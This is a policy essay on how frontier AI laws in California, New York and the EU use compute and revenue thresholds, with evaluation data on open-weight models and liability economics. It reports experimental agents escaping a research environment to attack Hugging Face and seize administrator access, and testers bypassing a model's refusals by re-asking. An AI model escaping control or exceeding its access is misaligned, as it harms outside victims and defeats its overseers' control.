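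The link between a model's abilities and the harm it causes is weaker still. Training compute measures none of the other factors in harm that Heim and Koessler identify: how many people want to misuse a model, whether attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, and how well society copes with attacks.

Compute does have practical advantages. It is easy to estimate early, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting compute while using the same methods would produce a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts most small developers without anyone having to check their accounts.

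### A first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter because they think cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold might have to notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine the safeguards. They would require a few urgent precautions before the results were in, such as protecting the model from theft, but would let the developer drop these if tests showed that the model was harmless.

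*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It also suggests that a law could have several thresholds with different duties. Open-weight models might need a lower one, because other people can train them further and nobody can withdraw them.

The EU comes fairly close to this design, because a provider can use test results to contest the presumption. California and New York have the filter but no second stage.

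Training compute is the least useful guide to danger for specialised scientific models. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler note that biological tools generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary chatbots. The state laws apply only to foundation models and the EU's presumption only to general-purpose ones, so most of these tools would not be covered at any threshold.

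Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends thresholds for the narrower purpose of addressing "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet. The largest new models will probably show these abilities first, so a regulator can set the threshold just above existing models, test any model that exceeds it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. The article deliberately leaves aside what to do once smaller models catch up, a question that has become much more pressing since 2024.

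### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) argued early and in detail against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

Comparisons of model size are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. Hooker also argued, independently of these comparisons, that better data and training methods were replacing raw compute and that thresholds ignored the compute models use after training.

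### Better methods and borrowed ability

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms do as much for language models every nine months as doubling the compute would. The estimate predates the recent boom in reinforcement learning, so the current pace may be different. If it holds, the compute needed for a given ability falls like this:

compute needed after *t* months = original compute × (1/2)^(*t*/9)

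A model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when Biden's order introduced that threshold, would take about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not evasion. They are right, but that progress has cut the compute needed by a factor of 16 in three years, and a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether it falls below the threshold because of better algorithms or because its developer evaded the law.

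Distillation can also keep a capable model under the threshold. Suppose a lab trains a student model with 40 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by a rival's model. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data. If the rival's model has 500 billion active parameters, generating the text takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP is still under the threshold. None of the three laws counts the compute used to train the rival's model.

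It is hard to know how much real developers have gained from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report also recommends penalties for such extraction, so the committee had a reason to emphasise it.

Better algorithms alone probably can't explain how quickly some developers catch up. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 30 months to reach the leaders' current level. The Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models are less than a year behind. Either they have far more than a tenth of the compute, or they have another source of capability, and distillation is an obvious candidate.

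### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, later stages of training usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They knew that these stages could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they expected pre-training to remain the main constraint.

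That began to change in late 2024, when developers learned to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the older post-training.

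The saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark, but it is large enough to matter for the law. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. With the same proportional saving, a developer could match it with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

GPT-5 may be an exception. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain small. It cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

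Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is therefore outdated. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. California counts both stages, so the model exceeds its 10^26 threshold, but a law with the same threshold that counted only pre-training would not cover it. Caputo worried in 2025 that the EU's term "cumulative" compute might not cover reasoning models. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this by counting all training that updates a model's parameters.

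### Computing at the moment of use

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, and none of the three laws counts the compute that customers use. Each answer takes very little compute compared with training. A model with 50 billion active parameters that processes 100 million tokens while working on one problem uses about 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

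The extra work can still make a large difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets models use up to 100 million tokens in its longest hacking tests and tracks how much further they get as they use more. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such a test costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A patient attacker can therefore buy many more attempts with a cheap model. If the model's weights are public, its developer can't limit how long anyone runs it.

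### Tests of open-weight models

The best evidence on how fast dangerous abilities spread comes from government tests of hacking. In mid-2026, UK AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with over ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts at each task. In one of the networks, The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model tried this attack ten times.

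The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broader set of nine benchmarks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public, so that a developer could not have trained on the answers.

UK AISI and CAISI then examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known vulnerability. Shen (2026) reports the overall scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

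*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, stands on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a proprietary model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it.

| Tester and date | Model | Subject | Distance behind the frontier |
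|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on simulated networks |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
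| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That estimate applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of its two open-weight models. On The Last Ones, a network test, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was released. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence comes from few models, and UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

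Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails the frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of hard science problems, scoring 74% against 79%, but scored an estimated 32% on hacking challenges, against 71%. CAISI had found a similar pattern with the older DeepSeek V3.1, which trailed most in software engineering and hacking. Eight months can be a big difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Across all subjects, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

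A lag measured in months also doesn't guarantee that the next jump will spread as quickly as the last. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months doesn't quite settle the matter, because Mantell and Stewart (2026) published it in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. Counting back from that date gives late March to late April, which includes most of the month in which both jumps occurred.

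None of these evaluations reports how much compute the models took to train, so they don't prove that any particular model fell below a compute threshold. GLM-5.2 may well be above 10^25 FLOP, since an earlier Zhipu model probably was. But the tests do show that companies with far less money than OpenAI can reach a given level of hacking ability within months, so a law that doesn't cover those companies gains only that much time.

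A model's lag behind the frontier is less reassuring when its weights are open. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't make users install a fix. An open-weight model that is six months behind could therefore be more dangerous in practice than a closed one at the frontier, even if both were trained with the same compute.

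### Biology

The public evidence on biology is thinner, and it suggests a smaller gap. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed to make a biological weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

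The two Chinese models provide the most useful evidence about compute thresholds. Each has between 30 and 40 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one. If the test is a fair measure, models well below both thresholds were already close to the frontier on one of the abilities that legislators fear most.

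Some caution is warranted because OpenAI ran the test itself, the result is over a year old, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. The strong models also all scored close together, so the test may be too easy to show differences between them.

### How Hooker's critique has held up

Hooker was right that reinforcement learning and longer answers would weaken the link between training compute and ability. Hooker also warned that the laws defined "FLOP" too loosely, and the Commission later had to publish detailed rules on which computation counts.

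The criticism that thresholds might have no practical effect has held up less well. No known model had passed 10^26 operations in mid-2024, but Grok 3 did so within a year. Small models have not replaced large ones at the frontier either. In UK AISI's tests since 2023, the models most capable of hacking have always been closed, and the recent leaders come from companies with vast computing resources. Heim and Koessler's complaint that Hooker overlooked the purpose of thresholds is fair when that purpose is to spot a new danger early. It is less convincing when applied to the state laws, because they have no second stage.

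Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures. Using a percentage would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would select models by rank instead of danger. If a country released 200 models in a year, a rule for the top 5% would cover ten of them, whether or not the other 190 could help someone attack a power grid.

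### Counting more, or testing more

One way to defend compute thresholds is to count more of the compute. Transformer suggested including the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions. All three laws now count reinforcement learning. Counting the compute used to answer questions would be difficult, because users decide how long to run a model. Adding a teacher model's training compute to its student's would cover distilled models, but the student's developer usually doesn't know how much compute the teacher used, and the rule might also cover small models that learned a little from a chatbot's output.

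Another defence is to use compute only to decide who has to run tests, which even some critics accept. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare compute to a vehicle's horsepower and argue that regulators should look at how people drive, but they would still keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Many of their examples, such as bias and unreliable answers, are outside the purpose of frontier laws, and Heim and Koessler agree that other rules should handle those.

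A two-stage system mostly fixes over-inclusion, since a harmless model above the threshold can pass its tests and avoid further obligations. It does nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody has to test it. Transformer argues that testing every model would mean thousands of pointless evaluations and would crush startups. That is a good argument against requiring every developer to test, but governments can also choose models and run the tests themselves. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking, not because of their training compute. As with the EU's power to designate models, though, such tests may come too late for an open-weight model.

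### How fast the errors grow

If algorithmic progress keeps halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, the best model that can stay just under a fixed threshold will improve each year as if its compute had grown 2.5 times. This error should worry legislators most. Reinforcement learning and distillation add to it, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer.

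Thresholds also cover more models unnecessarily over time, but counts of covered models overstate the problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that well over a hundred models could be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and most will be far behind the leaders but could still be dangerous. At the nine-month rate, a 10^26 model that used the methods of October 2026 would be about as capable as one that took 1.6 × 10^27 operations in October 2023, and more capable than any model the drafters of the American threshold had seen. Covering it is a mistake only if tests have shown that such models are safe, or if defences have improved enough to cope with them. Compute can also overstate ability when a developer uses it badly. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used over three times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating the best models from rival labs.

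A regulator could adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a proposal to do this, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, so that the law might specify "10^26 operations at 2023 efficiency". There is no agreed way to measure that efficiency, and the adjustment would not account for improvements in society's defences.

The adjustment would also bring in much smaller companies. The American threshold would now have to be about 6 × 10^24 operations to cover the same ability as in October 2023. A training run of that size costs less than $9 million, at $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed in the New York example.

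## Does a developer's revenue say anything about its risk?

High revenue usually means that a company has many users and can afford to run strong models that it hasn't released. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, and a company with little money has weaker financial reasons to be careful than a rich one. California and New York apply the revenue test only to developers that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the relevant question for these laws is whether, of two companies that have each trained a frontier model, the one with higher sales poses more risk.

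### Why revenue might track risk

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the most developed argument for applying frontier laws to large developers as companies instead of to particular models. They would identify those developers by spending rather than revenue, but several of their reasons also apply to revenue.

A company usually earns more when more people use its models, and wide use creates risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that attacks on a system with hundreds of millions of users could do dramatic harm even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it, or plant text in a model's training data that makes the model malfunction when it receives a certain signal. A single flaw could disrupt businesses in every industry at once.

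A model with more users also has more people who might misuse it. If one user in a million wants to attack somebody with it, a service with 200 million users has about 200 potential attackers. A service with 100,000 users has roughly a one in ten chance of having even one.

Revenue is only a rough measure of use. A company that sells a coding tool to 50,000 engineers for $10,000 a year each takes in $500 million, while a free chatbot with 50 million users may take in nothing. The European Commission avoids this problem because it can consider the number of users directly when it designates a model. Many harms from wide use also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If an attacker disabled a model that thousands of hospitals relied on, the damage could be enormous, but it would probably not count as expert help with weapons, an unsupervised attack by the model or a loss of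 control.

Revenue also helps pay for the next model. The $139 million training run in the New York example would cost 28% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.3% for one with $40 billion. But last year's revenue mostly reflects how well past models sold, and a company can also pay for a training run with money from investors who expect the next model to do well.

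The best argument for revenue concerns models that a company uses internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that lets a powerful model trade on financial markets, help build its successors or monitor the company's security. If the model's aims differed from its developer's, it could compromise everything it helped to build or guard. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. This difference helps explain why American law tends to regulate banks as companies and drugs individually.

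Companies with high revenue can pay for the chips and staff that this kind of internal use requires. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than any on the market. If so, a leading company can pose risks well beyond those of any model that outsiders can test. That is a good reason to put some duties on the company, whatever models it has released, but it supports using revenue only if high-revenue companies are the ones with such models.

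### What the incidents of 2026 show

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 all came from companies with revenue far above $500 million. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did.

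The complaint lists further incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information. A group of agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

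These incidents fit the argument about internal use well. The Hugging Face attack came from unreleased models, and the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. The attack doesn't support the argument about users, because no customer took part in it.

It is much harder to say whether small developers are safer, because there is no confirmed example of a frontier developer with little revenue to compare with the large ones. If every known frontier developer is large, every known incident at one will come from a large company, even if size has no effect on risk.

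Large companies also run far more tests. A startup that did one-hundredth as much testing as OpenAI, with agents that escaped just as often, would expect about 0.8 incidents over the period in which OpenAI had 80. It would have roughly a 45% chance of having none, so a clean record would be little evidence that its agents escape less often.

Differences in reporting could distort the picture further. Large developers must file more reports with California than small ones, and only large developers can be fined for not reporting. These duties made no difference in July. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Large companies probably also get more attention from journalists and researchers. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before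 OpenAI did, and a victim can also notice an attack from a small lab, if it can trace the source.

Revenue doesn't obviously predict incidents among the large companies either. OpenAI has more known incidents than Anthropic, but Anthropic had higher annualised revenue in mid-2026 (although the two count sales differently). That comparison is weak too, because the figure of 80 came from a state investigation, while Anthropic and Meta announced their own cases.

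The incidents are good evidence that large developers need strict duties. OpenAI had plenty of money, yet NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The incidents are almost no evidence that exempting small developers is safe.

SB 53 already put OpenAI in its upper tier, but the attack still triggered no duty to disclose, a weakness that no coverage test can fix. Wiener now says that Newsom should have accepted the broader SB 1047. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The requests that Constantin describes would change developers' duties without changing the size thresholds for coverage.

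### Risk without revenue

The case against using revenue to judge risk starts from the two conditions for catastrophic harm, neither of which involves sales. A model must be capable of causing the harm, and someone must get access to the model or lose control of it.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One sells access through its own website and takes in $1 billion a year. The other publishes its model's weights for free and takes in $20 million a year from consulting. The first can ban a customer who tries to build a weapon, and it can repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. The second can do neither, because people run the model on their own computers. California would still put the heavier duties on the first company, although the second has less control over how its model is used. Publishing the weights is part of the reason the second company's revenue is low,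 and it also makes the model riskier.

Some open-weight developers are rich companies, such as Alibaba and Meta. The problem is limited to developers that have a frontier model but no rich owner.

A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product has no customers who could misuse its model, so it avoids one important source of risk. But a thief could still steal the model, and the lab could still lose control of it during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the theft of algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a much stronger model with the same computing power. A lab of fifty researchers could have a secret as valuable as any of Google's and might spend less to protect it.

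A company also doesn't need large sales to run hundreds of agents. One of UK AISI's longest hacking tests costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so running 500 agents at that price would cost $42,500. Training a model that can carry out a serious attack is the expensive part, and the compute threshold already measures that, if imperfectly. Once a lab has such a model, a regulator can learn little from its revenue about whether it could have an accident like the one in July.

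Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of this objection. They write that rules for large companies might not be enough if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people build biological weapons. They suggest separate rules if only a manageable number of firms can build such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many can. They admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem, but they still think the leading companies would need special rules because some dangers would appear at those companies first. That is a convincing argument for extra duties for leading companies, but it doesn't justify lighter duties for a smaller company whose model is just as capable.

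### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer that escapes the heavier duties can still be sued if it does harm. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance (roughly, an activity that endangers or disturbs many people), so the case doesn't appear to rest mainly on SB 53. NPR and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, name the same two grounds.

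The complaint's opening pages do not mention SB 53 either. The complaint does allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, and these allegations come close to SB 53's rules on false statements and safety frameworks. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute.

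One plausible reason for relying on older laws is that the state had already said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In a separate dispute in February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusation.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky practices and pay penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. Other labs have had breakouts, but the state's complaint is largely about how OpenAI ran its tests. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs for weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the state.

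Neither the unfair competition claim nor the nuisance claim depends on a company's revenue or on how much compute it used, so California could have brought both against a startup with no sales. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. A lawsuit can move that cost to the developer only if the developer has enough money to pay it. This weakens an argument that someone who favours the revenue test might make, that small developers don't need much regulation because the prospect of a lawsuit will make them careful.

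### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for harm that a court holds it responsible for. Bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, so the company has too little reason to prevent any harm greater than its assets. If a court will always make it pay what it can, the cost it expects to bear is:

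expected liability = chance of harm × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $3 million would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer gains from taking it depends on how much the developer could pay in damages.

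| Developer's assets | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Gain or loss after paying $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Gains $2 million |
| $600 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Breaks even |
| $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |

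The developer with $100 million saves a tenth as much from the precaution as the one that can pay in full, although both pose the same danger to the public. If the poorer developer cares only about money, it will skip the precaution, as would any developer in this example with less than $600 million in assets.

The result depends partly on the legal rule. The table assumes that a developer must pay for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the $3 million precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it removes the developer's whole expected liability instead of half. The break-even point falls to $300 million in assets, since 1% of $300 million is $3 million. The developer with $100 million would save only $1 million, so it would still skip the precaution.

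Limited assets can also lead a company to take on projects that it should avoid. For example, an experiment that would earn $4 million but has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm has an expected harm of $10 million, so a company that could pay in full would cancel it. A company with only $100 million in assets would expect to lose $1 million in court, so it would go ahead. It also wouldn't voluntarily buy enough insurance, because its premiums would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

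A law based on ability to pay requires less of companies with few resources because they find it harder to afford a safety team and lawyers. But the threat of lawsuits also gives these companies less reason to be careful, since they may be unable to pay for all the damage they cause. That is a reason to regulate them more. Many companies just below the revenue threshold in SB 53 could probably pay for only part of the $1 billion in damage that the law treats as catastrophic.

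Regulation can deter a company that liability can't, because a fine only has to exceed the cost of the precaution, not the harm. If a law required the $3 million precaution and a regulator could reliably catch and fine anyone who skipped it, a $4 million fine would be enough, and a company with $100 million could pay it. SB 53 sets no civil penalties for small developers, so it doesn't deter them this way.

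### How far the problem applies to AI labs

Shavell's argument depends on assets, not revenue. A lab with no sales but $3 billion in the bank could pay for $1 billion of harm, at least until it spent the money on chips. The owners of a startup valued at $10 billion also have a strong reason to protect it, even if it owns little besides computers, because their shares would become worthless if a disaster bankrupted it. The problem is worst for a lab that has spent its money, has a capable model and needs a success soon to survive.

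A state can also try to hold executives personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, is seeking this against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Personal liability can make an executive more careful when the company has little to lose, though few individuals could pay $1 billion either.

A more basic reply to Shavell's argument is that the worst AI disasters could bankrupt any developer. Florida's complaint values OpenAI at more than $850 billion, but much of that value depends on expected future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy some of it just when victims needed the money. If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm and a company could pay only $100 billion, cutting the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $5 billion to the public but $500 million to the company. The company would therefore turn down a precaution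 that achieved this for $1 billion, even though the public benefit would far exceed the cost.

For harms this large, then, lawsuits give every developer too little reason to take care, and the case for regulating large companies doesn't depend on their being more reckless than small ones. Large developers still have more reason to take care than small ones, though the reply narrows the difference. In the same example, a developer with $100 million in assets would save only $500,000, a thousandth of what the large company would. For harms of a few billion dollars, which are probably more likely, the largest companies could pay in full while many small ones could not.

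Supporters of the revenue test can also point out that the basic tier still binds frontier developers with low revenue. The basic duties could help a state discover what went wrong and sue, but they would not make the developer in the worked example take the $3 million precaution, or explain in a safety framework why it decided not to. If the harm happened, its victims could recover at most $100 million of their $1 billion in losses.

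## Does exempting smaller developers answer the ladder-pulling charge?

The revenue test answers the part of the charge about startups' compliance costs, since California and New York require little of a developer with $500 million or less in revenue. It doesn't exempt a mid-sized rival whose revenue has passed that figure, and it can't show why a company like Anthropic supports these laws. In October 2026 David Sacks objected that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually burden most of Silicon Valley, even though that bill also has a revenue test.

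### Three claims in one charge

The charge is that compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on small companies, that the leading companies gain from this, and that they support the laws for that reason. Each claim can be true while the next is false. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* accepts that restaurant chains probably find regulations easier to follow than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. So a cost disadvantage needn't keep newcomers out. But opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the same is true of AI.

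An exemption directly addresses the first claim. If a startup doesn't have to write a safety framework, its larger rivals can't gain from what the framework would have cost it. The exemption has much less bearing on motives.

Sacks goes further than the general charge and, in Kahn's account, accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. SB 53 doesn't fit that description well, because its main duties resemble what several companies were already doing. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices when it endorsed the bill.

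### What compliance might cost

There are few reliable estimates of what it costs to comply with these laws, and people who make the ladder-pulling charge seldom offer one. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) warns of "steep compliance costs" but doesn't estimate them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's argument that richer companies could absorb the expense more easily, but it also gives no figure.

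A budget of $2 million a year would pay for eight staff at $250,000 each, which is probably enough to write a safety framework, keep it up to date, send summaries to the state and run a whistleblower channel. The table compares three assumed costs: $100,000 for California's basic duties, this $2 million, and $20 million for a much stricter law that required extensive testing and outside evaluators.

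| Developer's annual revenue | $100,000 a year | $2 million a year | $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.5% of revenue | 10% | 100% |
| $500 million | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| $40 billion | 0.00025% | 0.005% | 0.05% |

On these assumptions, the exemption cuts the small developer's burden from 10% of revenue to 0.5%. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue still pays 80 times as large a share of it as one with $40 billion, so the exemption moves some of the disadvantage from startups to mid-sized companies. That share is 0.4%, which is unlikely to determine which companies survive. Under the stricter law it would be 4%, which could hurt a company that is already losing money.

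Compliance also costs little compared with computing. A $2 million compliance bill is about 1.4% of the $139 million training run in the New York example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because powerful models take so much computing to train and run. If he is right, an exemption won't do much for a startup that can't raise money for chips.

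Delay could cost much more than paperwork. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on training chips, two idle weeks cost about $38 million. Sacks's complaint that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, is mostly about delay. He predicts long queues of models waiting for testing and approval. That would be a serious objection to a licensing system, but neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act requires a developer to get a model approved before release.

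### The economics of size exemptions

The basic reason to regulate small firms more leniently is that a fixed compliance cost is the same for every firm, while the harm a firm does usually grows with its size. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), by William Brock and David Evans, analysed when regulators should do this, long before anyone proposed a size exemption for AI.

Suppose a pollution programme costs each plant $50,000 a year and halves its emissions, and each tonne of emissions does $1,000 of damage. At a factory that emits 1,000 tonnes a year, the programme prevents $500,000 of damage, ten times its cost. At a workshop that emits 10 tonnes, it prevents $5,000, a tenth of its cost. Exempting the workshop makes society better off, even if nobody particularly wants to help small businesses.

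This reasoning carries over to frontier AI only if developers with less revenue do proportionately less harm. That is plausible for harms that depend on the number of users. But a lab with $20 million in revenue could train a model as dangerous as Google's, in which case the programme would prevent as much harm there as at Google. The efficiency argument then fails, and legislators have to defend the exemption as help for startups.

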